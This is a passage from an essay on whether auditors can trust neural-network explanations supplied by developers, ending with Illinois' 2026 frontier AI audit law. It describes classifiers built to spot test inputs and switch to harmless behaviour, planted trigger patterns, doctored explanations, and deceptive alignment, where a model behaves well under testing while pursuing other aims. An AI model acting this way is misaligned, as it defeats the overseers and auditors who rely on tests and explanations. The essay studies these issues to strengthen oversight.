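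Altered records are less reliable than real ones. Changing only a loan applicant's gender reveals the bank's discrimination, because the altered record still follows the tax rule. For an income of 1 on the bank's scale, the classifier outputs 0.73 for a man and 0.31 for a woman. But a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built might recognize an altered record as artificial and switch to its harmless rule. Comparing real records of similar men and women is safer, though the auditor may have few of them.

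Heo and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about their regulator, who could detect the bias with enough real records that include race. This check fails when the auditor's data don't contain what triggers the behaviour, such as a planted pattern or an assault rifle, because the network's answers will look normal. An explanation of the network's internal units would be most useful in these cases, but they are also where the developer has the most freedom to falsify it.

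#### Training records

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends audit trails, which are traceable logs of how a system was built and how it runs. Developers can already log code changes and training runs. Heo and colleagues, Bareeva and colleagues and Nanfack and colleagues all started with a normally trained network and retrained it. An auditor with a saved copy of the original network could compare its explanations with those of the retrained one and ask why they differ. Access to the training data would also reveal regularities like the one between income and tax.

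But the developer writes these records, and could leave out the retraining or build the manipulation in from the start. The 2020 report lists protection against tampering as something designers of audit trails have to consider. An auditor could repeat the training of a small classifier and check whether the result behaves similarly, but this is far too expensive for the largest models.

#### Networks built to be interpretable

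Geirhos and colleagues suggest restricting the networks themselves, so that a visualization narrows down what a unit can do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that are interpretable by design as an active research area, with examples such as concept bottleneck models and sparse decision trees.

An auditor needs to know whether the restriction comes from the network's structure or from training. If the structure guarantees that a unit's activation can't change faster than a known limit, the guarantee holds whatever weights the developer chose. If the developer says that training encouraged the same property, the auditor still has to verify that claim. Even a transparent structure isn't enough, as the bank's loan model shows. The model is only a weighted sum of three numbers, but its weights still mislead anyone who doesn't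 know how the inputs are related.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Current audits of AI developers deal mainly with large language models, to which feature visualization hardly applies. Auditors need other methods to look inside these models, but the question of who controls the evidence remains. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, list monitoring for signs of dangerous reasoning among the goals of interpretability research. They write that the field still has a long way to go on most of these goals.

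Auditors can't simply replace feature visualizations with behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues point out that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but has other aims. An auditor's own data may not expose such a model, so evidence about its internals would be valuable. Their survey also lists malicious exploitation among the risks of research on internal mechanisms.

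On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a company follows the safety framework it must publish. The framework must describe how the company uses independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new review. The review requirement is relevant to networks that change after an inspection, although the developer writes the criteria for when a new review is needed.

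An auditor could do much of a compliance audit without inspecting the network, by using documents, test results and interviews, most of which come from the developer. The law also focuses on catastrophic risk, which Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so a biased loan model like the bank's would not fall under it.

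The summaries of the law differ on what the state will see. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that state agencies receive the full audit reports and the public gets redacted summaries, whereas Hunton says the agencies' reports are also summarized and redacted. This matters for internal evidence, because an official who sees only a summary can't check which explanations the auditor produced independently and which the developer supplied.

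Industry groups objected to the audits while the bill was before the legislature. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that there were enough specialist and accounting firms to do the work. TechNet's objection has some merit where auditors interpret a model's internals, since researchers still disagree about how much evidence is needed to say what a single unit does.

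The law may also affect a developer's motive to deceive. From January 2027, it prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. That prohibition could cover a doctored explanation that a company offers as evidence of safety. CBS News reports penalties of up to $3 million per violation. That is less than 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the audits.
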